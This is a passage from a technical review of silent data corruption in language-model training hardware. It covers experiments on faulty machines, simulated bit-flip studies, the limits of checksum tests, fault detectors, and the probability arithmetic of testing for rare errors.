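| 15 | 1 in 140 trillion | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| 2 | None | None | 0.2% |

Error rates varied widely between machines. Machine 11 got almost 3% of the values in its forward attention blocks wrong, while the layer-by-layer figures suggest that machine 15 produced about five wrong values in the entire run. Machines 2, 3 and 12 made no errors in this experiment, although all three had failed the provider's tests.

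Relative error exaggerates the damage when the correct value is close to zero. If the correct value is 10^−15 and the machine returns 0.01, the relative error is ten trillion, yet the 0.01 may be harmless. This may be why machine 9 had a relative error of nearly ten trillion but its gradients were never more than 1.7% off.

The errors also came in bursts. Machines 7 and 14 computed correctly most of the time, with occasional spikes of wrong values. Machines 10 and 11 had a high peak of errors in the first few steps, probably because starting a training run puts a heavier load on the system. Any of these four machines could have passed a short test during a quiet period.

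### Errors in the gradient

In the second experiment, each step began with correct weights, so the error in the gradient came from that step alone. The team measured it as

‖*g*′ − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖

where *g* is the correct gradient, *g*′ is the faulty machine's, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the correct gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and the faulty machine returns (3, 4.25), the error is 0.25 / 5, or 5%.

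The largest error at any step on any machine was 5.1%, and 12 of the 15 machines never exceeded 2%. In a data-parallel run, averaging would shrink one machine's error further. But a low percentage does not rule out serious damage to a small part of the model. The gradient has about eight billion entries, and a few of them could be completely wrong without changing its length much.

This experiment also showed that measuring errors can suppress them. Machines 2, 3 and 12, which had made no errors in the block experiment, all made some here. Machine 14 had made errors only rarely over 4,000 steps of the block experiment, but its gradients were now wrong at every step. Ma and colleagues explain that stopping after every block to compare results leaves the accelerators less busy, so they make fewer errors. Each step now also involved 32 times as much computation, with twice as many layers and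 16 times as many text sequences, which must account for part of the increase but would not by itself turn a rare fault into a constant one. Two faulty GPUs at ByteDance likewise made fewer errors while engineers recorded their intermediate results.

### Nearly the same loss, different weights

In the third experiment, the team let each pair train without corrections. The training loss on all 15 faulty machines stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights gradually diverged. Machine 13 matched its partner exactly until its first error at step 450, after which its weights diverged quickly.

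On most machines the weights drifted at a similar rate, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly acts as a trigger. It moves the weights slightly, which slightly changes the next gradient, and training amplifies the difference from there. If the difference grew by 1% per step, for example, it would be about 60 billion times larger after 2,500 steps. One early error can therefore matter as much as thousands of later ones.

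Drift proves that an error occurred, but not that it did harm. In ordinary training, which does not fix the order of operations, rounding differences between two healthy machines would probably cause the same kind of drift. The team did not measure how far two healthy pre-training runs drift apart when, for example, they see the data in a different order, so there is no normal amount of drift to compare with.

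A normal loss is equally weak evidence that the model is unharmed. The loss is an average over all the text in a step, so a model could become worse at one uncommon subject and slightly better elsewhere without visibly changing the curve. A normal loss also does not show that the hardware is working. Machine 10 kept corrupting its blocks and gradients, but its loss curve matched the healthy one in both pre-training and the later fine-tuning. A loss spike does not show when a fault began, because the machine may already have been making errors for an unknown time.

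### Fine-tuning on six tasks

To find out whether the errors made models worse, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular task. They did this on every machine and counted how many answers in the final test differed from those of the model trained on healthy hardware.

Training is always partly a matter of chance, so they needed to know how many answers would change without any fault. They therefore repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy machine with a different random seed, the number that determines the order of the training examples. The figures for faulty machines below leave out two failed runs on machine 6:

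| Task | Accuracy, healthy machine | Accuracy, faulty machines | Answers changed by a new seed | Most answers changed by a faulty machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.7–90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 34.5–38.6% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 84.2–88.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 89.9–90.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
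| RACE | 87.5% | 87.1–88.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

Of the 90 runs on faulty machines, 28 gave exactly the same answers as the healthy run. In most of the others, the faulty hardware changed fewer answers than the new seed did. The exception is ScienceQA, where six machines changed more answers, although none scored below the healthy machine. The comparison is rough because the team tried only one other seed.

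Accuracy alone would have hidden most of these changes. On MathQA, the model from machine 5 scored 37.19% and the one from the healthy machine scored 37.22%, but they disagreed on 35% of the questions. A similar test score is therefore poor evidence that a model is unchanged. The disagreement is no cause for alarm here, since a new seed changed even more answers.

Only machine 6 clearly caused harm. On CosmosQA and RACE, its models got every question wrong, whereas Mistral-7B had scored 56% and 74% before fine-tuning. Even random guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so these models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The loss in the CosmosQA run spiked near the end. Machines 4 and 7 had spikes in the middle of the same task, but their training recovered and their final models were normal.

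Machine 6 would not have stood out in either of the earlier experiments. It got only one value in 580 million wrong, and its gradient error never exceeded 0.4%. Machine 11, which made the most errors, produced normal models on all six tasks. The harm seems to have depended less on the size of the errors than on where and when they occurred. *TrainSDC* (2026) makes the same point using simulated faults, some of which cause a large deviation that soon fades, while others do lasting damage.

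Machine 10's constant errors therefore did not show up in the loss, but the damage to machine 6's CosmosQA model did. An operator can reasonably treat a late spike in the loss as a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The absence of a spike is much weaker evidence that a model is undamaged, because these six tests cover only a small part of what a language model can do.

### Why the checksum test failed

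Ma and colleagues also tried the checksum test on all the model's linear layers, which multiply data by a matrix of weights. The test often detected errors on machine 14 but few or none on the other fourteen machines.

One reason is that the test they used tolerates very large errors. It raises an alarm only if the two versions of a row sum differ by more than

*K* × *u* × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

where *K* is the number of products added up for each entry and *u* is the relative spacing of numbers in the format. For this formula, ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Take two matrices of size 4,096 with random entries between −1 and 1, in 32-bit floating point. The limit comes to about 2,200, while a typical entry of the product is about 21. A faulty unit could flip the sign of such an entry, or multiply it by 50, without setting off the alarm.

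Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) report in *V-ABFT* that worst-case limits of this kind are 10,000 to 100,000 times the actual rounding error. They instead estimate the rounding error from the average and spread of the numbers in each matrix. For bfloat16, this lowers the limit to 48–158 times the actual error, with no false alarms in their tests.

The formula also works only if *K* × *u* is at most 0.01. With *K* at 4,096, the product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit format but 32 in bfloat16. When the team tried the test in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines, so they ran the experiment in 32-bit format.

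*Calibrating the Checksum* fills this gap with a limit for bfloat16 measured from 20,000 products computed without injected errors, aiming for one false alarm per million products. With that limit, the test caught 304 of 400 injected flips in exponent bits (76%), short of the 90% target set in advance. A better limit therefore helps, but many errors are still too small for this form of the test to catch. Lei and colleagues went further with Aegis by checking sums before the final rounding.

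The change to 32-bit format may also have affected the result because the test may have used different circuits from those that training normally uses. At ByteDance, four faulty GPUs gave wrong matrix products in other formats but correct ones in bfloat16. A difference in circuits could be why machine 14 often set off the checksum alarm, although it had rarely gone wrong in the block experiment, which used bfloat16.

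Ma and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Computing checksums kept the accelerators less busy, which may have reduced errors. The errors may also have occurred outside matrix multiplication, because the tests that chips pass before entering service already concentrate on it. ByteDance's evidence supports this, since only four of its 23 faulty GPUs first went wrong in an ordinary matrix product.

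The team concludes that repeating calculations may be the most reliable way to detect SDC, and proposes adding a spare copy of the model to a data-parallel run. At each step, the spare copy would repeat the work of one group of machines and compare gradients. This adds little computation to a large run, but it could take a long time to find a fault. With 1,000 groups and a fault that affects one step in 100, the spare copy would catch an error about once in 100,000 steps, or every 23 days at 20 seconds per step.

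### Training conditions that make errors harmful

The three Amazon researchers then studied why similar errors ruined one model and left others unharmed. Their follow-up was written for IEEE Micro's *Special Issue on Silent Data Corruptions*, planned for January–February 2026. They used 12 faulty machines and again compared deterministic training runs with the same runs on healthy hardware, but this time they also varied the training.

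Two of the settings they changed affect how stable training is. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. The other, β₂, belongs to the optimiser, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. A higher β₂ averages over a longer period, so the optimiser reacts more slowly when gradients suddenly grow. The researchers trained for 5,000 steps and called a faulty machine's result worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy machine's:

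| Starting point | Learning rate | β₂ | Final loss, healthy machine | Worst faulty machine | Machines with a worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | +0.17% | 0 |
| From scratch | 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | +0.32% | 0 |
| From scratch | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | Training diverged | 5 |
| From scratch | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | +0.27% | 0 |
| From scratch | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | +3.08% | 6 |
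| Healthy checkpoint, step 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.607 | +0.05% | 0 |
| Healthy checkpoint, step 3,000 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 2.685 | +1.21% | 5 |

With cautious settings, the faulty machines did about as well as the healthy one, and some did better. With the highest learning rate, five of the 12 did worse and one run diverged, meaning that its loss rose and never recovered. The same learning rate gave the healthy machine its lowest loss of any run from scratch. Developers who tune for the best result may therefore be choosing the settings most vulnerable to faulty hardware.

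The researchers conclude that errors do more harm during warm-up, the period that usually begins training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Here, warm-up lasted 1,750 steps, and the run that diverged did so after a loss spike at around step 2,000. When the researchers instead started the faulty machines from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, with the same settings, no machine did noticeably worse. Errors can still do harm later in training, though. With a higher β₂, five machines did worse even from a healthy checkpoint, while training on the healthy machine was stable.

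Some of the five worse results may be due to chance, in training so unstable that any small disturbance would have upset it. In the least stable setting, the researchers also tried capping each gradient value. The loosest cap should have changed training the least, but it raised the healthy machine's final loss by 1.6%, while a cap five times tighter raised it by only 0.1%. Small changes can evidently move the final loss by more than 0.5% without any hardware fault. The follow-up reports no healthy runs with other seeds that could settle whether chance was responsible.

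### Larger models and limits on gradients

Some faults appeared only when the model was large enough. One machine made errors when the model represented each token with 2,048 numbers, but not with 1,024. Another trained the default model, with 2,304 numbers per token, without any error, and also completed training normally with 4,096. With 6,144, its gradients spiked, the loss rose slowly and the run ended in NaN. The researchers think larger models keep the hardware busier or produce more extreme values. In either case, a machine can pass a small test job and then fail on the real one.

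When the researchers skipped the steps that produced NaN, the run still diverged after 1,500 steps. The steps they kept already contained exploding gradients.

They also tested whether limiting the gradients would contain the damage. All their runs already limited the length of the whole gradient, but one corrupted entry can still change its direction. The first method caps every entry at a fixed size. The second allows each entry *g* to grow only to

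|*g*| ≤ √(*θV*)

where *V* is the recent average of *g*² for that weight and *θ* sets how large a jump to allow. With *θ* at 100, an entry can be at most ten times its typical recent size.

In the setting where one run had diverged, only the tightest fixed cap prevented divergence, and it raised the healthy machine's loss by 2.2%. The adaptive limit prevented divergence at every value of *θ* tested. With *θ* at 100, it raised the healthy machine's loss by 0.6%, and only one other machine did noticeably worse than the healthy one. Neither method prevented the NaN in the largest model. Such limits also leave errors of normal size unchanged.

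### From one machine to a large cluster

In both studies, each model trained entirely on one machine. This makes the effects of a fault easier to see than in a cluster, where the same machine might do a thousandth of the work. But a cluster trains for months, which gives a rare fault many more chances to occur at a bad moment. Neither study tested which of these two effects is larger.

The runs were also short. Pre-training in the first study covered about 2.6 billion tokens. The team ran 2,500 steps of a learning-rate schedule designed for 100,000, and the first 2,000 of those steps were warm-up. None of these runs had a loss spike, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs or larger models might have.

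All the faulty machines had already failed a test, so the results are weak evidence about faults that tests miss. A machine counted as healthy if it passed the same tests, and the follow-up assumes that such a machine never produces SDC. That is doubtful because standard tools at ByteDance missed most of the known faulty GPUs. An undetected fault in one healthy machine would probably have caused a disagreement with the others, but an error they shared would have gone unnoticed.

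The researchers also could not control when or where the errors occurred, and they had no physical access to the hardware, so they could not find the defective circuit. They saw that machine 6 ruined two models, but they could not move its error to another layer or an earlier step to see whether the models would still have been ruined. For this reason, and because faulty machines are hard to obtain, most researchers simulate the faults, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) does.

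## Experiments with simulated faults in training

Fault injection gives researchers the control that Amazon's team lacked. They can put an error in a particular layer, bit and training step, and repeat the run with everything else unchanged. They don't need faulty hardware, so they can run thousands of experiments. But they have to decide what a simulated fault looks like, and much of the disagreement between their results comes from that decision.

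Simulating a chip's circuits gives the most realistic errors but is far too slow for training a model. In *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, Yi He (2023) estimated that a million such experiments on a small image classifier would take 46,000 years on eight processor threads. Some researchers therefore simulate the circuits only for short calculations and copy the resulting errors into a real training run. Others skip circuit simulation and flip bits directly in the numbers that the training software uses.

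### Millions of injected errors

Yi He's team, which included engineers from Google, used the circuits of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published, to work out how a one-off bit flip in each part of the chip would change a layer's output. The team checked its new predictions against 40,000 circuit simulations. It then injected more than 2.9 million errors into training runs on Google's TPUs, one per run. Most of the models were image classifiers.

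Depending on the model, 82.3–90.3% of the simulated errors made no significant difference to the final accuracy. In most runs accuracy was slightly higher, perhaps because a little noise can help training. The other 9.7–17.7% caused problems, including NaNs and four kinds of lasting damage that produced no error message. In one of the four, accuracy fell slowly for 10 to 100 steps and then stayed low. Engineers later saw the same pattern in data centres and traced it to hardware.

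The lasting damage came from values that the software carries over between steps, such as the optimiser's running record of the size of recent gradients. One enormous gradient inflates that record, which makes later updates too small to improve the model until the record decays. With a decay factor of 0.999 per step, a value of 10^19, about the largest the team saw, would take about 44,000 steps to fall to 1.

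He and colleagues found that such abnormal values always appeared within two steps of the error. Their proposed check repeats the last two steps if these values exceed fixed limits, and it slows training by at most 0.025%. Later researchers objected that gradients in language-model training vary so much that a fixed limit is hard to justify.

### Four studies from 2026

Tung and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Duke University, simulated faulty circuits but did not train a model. Six of them also worked on the study by Tyagi and colleagues, which copied errors from simulated circuits into training. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao of the Technical University of Berlin flipped bits in the inputs to GPU instructions. *TrainSDC*, from Zhejiang University and Huawei, corrupts the outputs of individual parts of a model.

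| Study | Simulated fault | Models trained | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues | One point in a GPU circuit stuck at 0 or 1 | None, only 63 short test programs | 25,000 cases of SDC |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Error patterns from simulated circuits, recurring at random on one of 16 GPUs | GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters | 7,664 complete training runs |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | One flipped bit in an input to a matrix-multiply instruction, in a share of the steps | LLaMA-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters | 63 runs of 10,000 steps, a third of them without faults, and many shorter runs |
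| *TrainSDC* | One-off errors, each flipping four bits in 10 to 100,000 values | Four models with between 124 million and about a billion parameters | Runs of about 800 to 950 steps, with up to 813 errors each |

### Errors that a faulty circuit produces

Tung and colleagues spent more than three million hours of simulator time simulating a GPU cut down to two of its main processing blocks. Their test programs added and multiplied numbers and matrices in several formats. The simulations produced 25,000 cases of silent data corruption (SDC) and 28,000 cases in which the program hung or the hardware reported an error. The SDC cases contained about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per case. About half of these values were zeros, and only 1.01% were NaNs or infinities.

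These are shares of wrong values, not of faults. One NaN is enough to disrupt a training step, and if the NaNs and infinities were spread evenly, the average case would contain about 240 of them, but they were more common with faults in the matrix units than elsewhere. A NaN check could therefore catch more than one fault in 100, even though the 1% figure shows that most wrong values look like ordinary numbers.

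The experimental set-up partly explains the large share of zeros. The memory for the results initially held zeros, so a fault that stopped the GPU from writing a result left a zero there. In a real training job, that memory might hold numbers from an earlier calculation, and the fault would leave those instead.

Faults in the control logic, which schedules the GPU's work, often corrupted 20–75% of a processing block's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted less. The wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals, such as every fourth or sixteenth position, because a GPU processes data in groups and one faulty path serves several members of each group.

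Many injection tools flip one random bit in one random value, so they do not reproduce the zeros or the regular patterns. An earlier study by He, on trained models, showed that this method underestimated an accelerator's failure rate by a factor of up to 25. Even Tyagi and colleagues, who recorded more than 6,000 error patterns from a simulated H100, gave more weight to single-bit flips when they injected errors into training. This weighting is hard to reconcile with Tung and colleagues' finding that such flips made up under 40% of bit-flip errors.

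### How much training can absorb

Tyagi and colleagues gave one of 16 GPUs a permanent defect that acts only some of the time. At each step, the defect corrupted a result with a fixed probability, from 0.1% to 100% depending on the run. They measured the damage by the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Runs without faults differed by up to 1%, so they counted a result as unchanged if it was within 1% of the normal value of 28.54. The smaller model gave these results:

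| Number format | Unchanged | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (float16) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Most runs ended normally, but these percentages depend on the mix of fault rates that the researchers chose to test, so they are not the odds for a real faulty GPU. The study ranks the 8-bit format as the most resilient because the finished models differed little from one another, but that comparison excludes crashed runs, of which the 8-bit format had the most.

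Perplexity stayed within its normal range when the defect acted in 1% of steps or fewer, and got worse from 5% upwards. Even with a fault at every step, the median float16 run reached a perplexity of 28.58. But the worst 5% of runs had a perplexity of at least 192.4, which is very poor. A typical result is therefore a poor guide to the risk from one particular defect. Errors that began early in training did more damage than later ones, as the Amazon researchers found on real machines.

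Altenbernd and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency in their smallest model, using a fault that they already knew to be harmful:

| How often the fault occurred | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.30 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Here the harm from a fault in 1% of steps was measurable because the loss normally varied by only about 0.006 between runs. The model can recover between occasional errors, but not when every update is wrong. Neither study gives a general threshold, because the fault rate that counts as harmless depends on the kind of fault and on how small a change the researchers can measure.

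### The forward and backward passes

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit of an instruction's input in turn to find out which bits matter. Flips in the sign or fraction did not noticeably change the final loss. Some exponent flips raised it, and others produced NaNs. A matrix product adds up many terms, so doubling one term or reversing its sign usually changes the total very little, but an exponent flip can make one term larger than all the others together.

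Errors in the backward pass did much more damage than errors in the forward pass. Backward errors raised the gradient norm from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and sometimes to infinity, whereas forward errors caused no such jumps. The damage did not clearly depend on which processing block of the GPU had the fault.

Most training software limits the damage by clipping the gradient. If the gradient *g* is longer than a limit *τ*, the software replaces it with

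(*τ* / ‖*g*‖) × *g*

If the clipping limit is 1 and the gradient's length is one million, clipping makes every entry a million times smaller. This prevents a huge update from the corrupted entry, but it also shrinks the correct entries, so the model learns almost nothing from that step. If the length is infinite, the scaling factor is zero. The length can be computed as infinite even when every entry is finite, because squaring 10^20 gives 10^40, which is too large for a 32-bit number. In a data-parallel run, one such error would waste every machine's work for that step. Without clipping, one run stopped learning because the optimiser's running record became infinite.

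Tyagi and colleagues also distinguished between the two gradients that each layer computes in the backward pass, one to pass back to the layer before it and another to update its own weights. Errors in the weight gradients had little effect, even though these gradients directly change the model's parameters. Errors in the gradients passed between layers, and in the outputs of the forward pass, were much more harmful, crashing about 60% of runs at the same fault rates.

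The researchers explain that averaging over 16 GPUs dilutes an error in a weight gradient. Dilution can't be the whole reason, because in ordinary data-parallel training the other errors are also averaged before they reach the shared weights. A more likely reason is that an error in a weight gradient affects one set of weights, while an error passed between layers can affect the gradients of many before the averaging.

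The studies disagree about faults in the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that these faults had little influence on the final loss, but Tyagi and colleagues found them as dangerous as faults in the most sensitive part of the backward pass. The two groups injected different faults. Altenbernd's group flipped one bit in a narrow part of one GPU, while Tyagi's group reproduced error patterns that could corrupt a whole block of values. Tyagi's group also counted crashes, and NaNs appeared in the forward pass in both studies.

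*TrainSDC* supports the Berlin result for errors that affect only a few values. In tests on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, errors in ten values at a time raised the final loss by 0.0172. Protecting only the backward pass cut this increase to 0.0003, while the better of the two forward-pass protections cut it only to 0.0144, so most of the lasting harm came from the backward pass.

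The protection for the backward pass works because flipping an exponent bit makes a number larger if the bit was 0 and smaller if it was 1. Take a gradient value of 2^−20, or about one in a million. Bfloat16 stores its exponent as 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left, which is worth 16, multiplies the value by 65,536. *TrainSDC* first multiplies all gradients by 2^15, which changes the stored exponent to 122, or 01111010. The same flip now divides the value by 65,536, and losing one small entry barely affects the optimiser. The software divides the gradients by 2^15 before updating the weights. The highest exponent bit is 0 in both cases, so flipping it still produces an enormous number. With 100,000 corrupted values at a time, this protection on its own did not prevent infinities.

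### Harm without a warning

A crash costs time, but it does not leave anyone with a damaged model that looks normal. Tyagi and colleagues describe four ways in which a run can go wrong without stopping immediately:

| Pattern | What happens to the loss | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Brief spikes, then a return to normal | NaNs |
| Spike and degrade | Rises steadily | Frequent NaNs |
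| Silent degradation | Settles above the normal level | None unless engineers know the normal level |
| Gradual drift | Looks normal while the weights diverge | None |

When a NaN appears, the software skips the update and reduces the factor by which it scales up the gradients. This works for occasional NaNs, but if they are frequent, the software skips so many updates that the model stops learning. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), the Amazon follow-up study, reports a comparable failure on a real faulty machine, where training diverged even though the software skipped every step with a NaN.

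In the float16 runs, most of the lasting harm came with a warning, a NaN or infinity in the loss. This warning appeared in 14.6% of runs, and about 60% of those (nearly 9% of all runs) finished with a worse model. Since 11% of all runs ended with a changed perplexity, only about 2% changed without the warning, though the larger model had a somewhat higher share of changed results.

Faults may also do harm that doesn't show up in perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues tested the larger model on filling in missing words in children's books and on working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. Models from the "spike and recover" and "gradual drift" groups had close to normal perplexity but scored lower than the fault-free models. This is weaker evidence than a change in perplexity, because test answers vary a lot between fault-free runs. In Amazon's experiments, a new random seed alone changed up to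 57% of the answers.

*TrainSDC* examines how long the damage lasts. It compares the loss *L* in a faulty run with the loss in a clean one, and records both the largest difference at any step and the difference at the last step *T*:

*D*(maximum) = the largest value of *L*(faulty) − *L*(clean)

*D*(final) = *L*(faulty) − *L*(clean) at step *T*

The two measures ranked errors in the forward pass differently. Errors in the feed-forward parts of the model caused some of the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but normal updates soon reduced these jumps. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers attention uses to calculate how relevant tokens are to each other, caused only modest jumps but left the largest differences at the end.

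Attention hides the size of such errors because it turns relevance scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If their values are 10, 12 and 11, the weighted average is 10.6. An error that changes the first score to 0 changes the weights to 21%, 58% and 21%, and the average to 11.4. The result is wrong but still lies between 10 and 12, as any weighted average of these values must. The model learns from the wrong tokens, but the update looks normal. An error that changed the value 12 to 12,000 would be easy to detect because the average would be about 2,900.

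These lasting differences were small. In one of the models, clean runs differed by up to 0.0093 during training but by less than 0.0005 at the end, so *TrainSDC* could measure a much smaller effect at the last step than an engineer could notice earlier in the run. Tyagi and colleagues would have counted many of these results as unchanged, because a 1% change in perplexity corresponds to a difference of about 0.01 in the loss. The runs were also too short to show whether the differences would have faded over a full training run.

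### How well the detectors work

Altenbernd and colleagues designed a detector that looks at the updates to the weights. For each group of weights, it calculates the typical size of the update, and it keeps the largest result, *R*. It raises an alarm if *R* changes between two steps by more than

*μ* / (*α* × √*ΔG*)

Here *μ* is the average change in *R* during warm-up, *ΔG* is any increase in the gradient's length since the last step, and *α* sets the sensitivity. With *α* at 0.05, as in the main tests, an increase of 4 in the gradient's length puts the limit at ten times the average change, while an increase of 10,000 lowers it to a fifth of the average. The detector therefore reacts more readily when both signals jump together. It also raises an alarm if the gradient's length is NaN or infinite.

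After an alarm, the software repeats the step. The researchers tested this with faults that occurred about once in 100 steps and lasted for one to five steps:

| Parameters | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and the detector | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.0% |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.6% |

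Without the detector, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 of its 10,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The detector prevented almost all of this loss. But the test used the faults with the most obvious effects. The researchers also switched the fault off while the software repeated a step, whereas a real defect might produce the same error again.

*TrainSDC* tested the same detector on two other models, where it worked less well. When each error affected ten values, the detector reduced the harm to the final loss by only about 40%. When each error affected 100,000 values, runs without protection failed completely, while runs with the detector ended with a loss at most 0.0054 too high. The detector also slowed training by 11–12%, perhaps because of differences in the software. Checking for NaNs or spikes in the loss barely reduced the harm from ten-value errors.

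The researchers' own system uses two checks in the forward pass. It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results, much as Aegis does with recomputed values. For the rest, it looks for a GPU whose outputs change in size much more than those of the other GPUs. In each test run, they injected 403 errors into the forward pass:

| Values corrupted by each error | Errors detected, Llama 3.2 | Errors detected, Qwen3 |
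|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

Repeating the calculation detected every error in the queries and keys, regardless of size. All the misses were in other parts of the model. There was one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 60 unnecessary repeats. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even several hundred repeats would add little computation.

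The system missed more than half of the ten-value errors, yet the final loss was almost the same as in clean training. Most of the missed errors were evidently harmless, at least over these 814 steps. The detection rates exclude errors in the backward pass, which the system makes less harmful but is not designed to detect. They are also based on the assumption that repeating a calculation never repeats the error.

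### Comparison with real faulty hardware

The simulations reproduce the main result from Amazon's faulty machines, where the loss stayed normal while the weights slowly diverged. Altenbernd and colleagues tested 15 types of matrix calculation and found that the weights differed from those in the clean run in every test, even when the loss did not.

The patterns in simulated circuits also resemble some real errors. ByteDance found a GPU whose wrong values came mostly in runs of four, and another that returned numbers near zero, infinities and large values with the wrong sign. A single flipped bit could explain some of these values but not the regular spacing. But on Alibaba's processors, 72–98% of bit-flip errors involved only one bit, according to Tung and colleagues. This may be because processors differ from GPUs, or because real defects differ from simulated ones. The simulation included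 only defects that hold a point in the circuit at 0 or 1, while many chip-testing experts attribute silent errors to slow signals. Tung and colleagues argue that both kinds of defect would produce similar errors because the errors spread along the same circuits, but they did not simulate slow signals.

Single-bit injection can understate the harm from a real defect, which may corrupt thousands of values at once. It can also overstate the harm if researchers concentrate on exponent bits, which flipped least often in the simulated circuits. In the Amazon experiment that measured gradient errors, the gradients were off by at most 5.1%, while the jumps in Berlin reached 10^19. Extreme errors do occur in practice, but they are the easiest to notice. In one Meta model, 32 parameters jumped by more than ten million.

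The simulated faults were also far more frequent than faults in a typical cluster. Errors in 1% or 10% of steps are realistic for some individual machines, since one at Amazon computed a wrong gradient at every step. But ByteDance's engineers identified only 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their own rates as a stress test.

Their experiments also covered only matrix multiplication, although 19 of ByteDance's 23 faulty GPUs first went wrong in some other operation.

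## The probability that testing finds a rare error

Researchers set the error rate when they simulate a fault, but nobody knows a real chip's error rate in advance, so testers have to decide how many checks are enough. They can use elementary probability to decide this if every check has the same chance of exposing the fault and the checks are independent. Real faults often violate both conditions, which can make them much harder to find than their average error rate suggests.

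### How many checks are enough

Call an operation checked if someone compares its result with the correct answer. If each checked operation goes wrong with probability *p*, it gives the right answer with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent operations all give the right answer with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* must equal 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

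*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

An error that occurs once in a million operations takes about three million checks to find with 95% probability. One million checks would find it only 63% of the time. Raising the probability to 99.9% takes about 6.9 million checks, a little over twice as many as 95% requires.

If *n* checks reveal no error, the same formula puts *p* below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. For example, Rubrik ran the encrypting half of AES-GCM billions of times without an error, which puts the error rate of that operation below about three in a billion. The 95% means that a chip with a higher error rate would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. The share of passing chips that are healthy may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many were faulty to begin with.

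### Three faults at a billion checks a second

An arithmetic unit that starts one operation per clock cycle can perform roughly a billion a second. If a tester could check them all, three very different faults would take these times to find:

| Fault | Error rate | Checks for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrik's faulty multiplication | About 1 in 20 million | 60 million | 0.06 seconds |
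| One pair of 16-bit inputs | 1 in 4.3 billion | 13 billion at random | 13 seconds |
| One 64-bit pattern | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 5.5 × 10^19 at random | 1,750 years |

The first error rate comes from the single failure that Rubrik printed, on iteration 19,690,169. One failure gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 780 million. Even at the lowest rate, the test would take only a few seconds. Computing the correct product in software is slower, but 60 million checks would still take only a minute at a million checks a second.

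Rubrik's fault lasted because nobody checked that instruction, not because it was rare. AES-GCM needs at least one such multiplication for every 16 bytes of data. If real data triggered the fault as often as the test did, encrypting one gigabyte would have produced at least three errors. Rubrik's failures came about two months apart, probably because of when its work happened to run on the faulty machine. Rubrik now suggests that companies run millions of encryptions and decryptions on a new machine before trusting it with data. Each cycle of encryption and decryption involves several multiplications, so about ten million cycles would probably have exposed this fault.

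If a multiplier gives the wrong product for only one pair of 16-bit numbers, trying every pair once is certain to find the fault. There are 2^32 pairs, or about 4.3 billion, so this takes 4.3 seconds at a billion tests per second. The same number of random tests would repeat some pairs and miss others. The division error in Intel's 1994 Pentium processor affected about one random division in nine billion, so 27 seconds of random tests at this speed would have about a 95% chance of finding it.

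Trying every pair works only if the circuit has no memory of earlier inputs. If the error also depends on the previous pair, there are 2^64 combinations, which would take 585 years to try. A multiply-accumulate unit typically has as many combinations even without memory, because it adds the product of two 16-bit numbers to a 32-bit running sum. Testing every multiplication would leave most of the additions untested.

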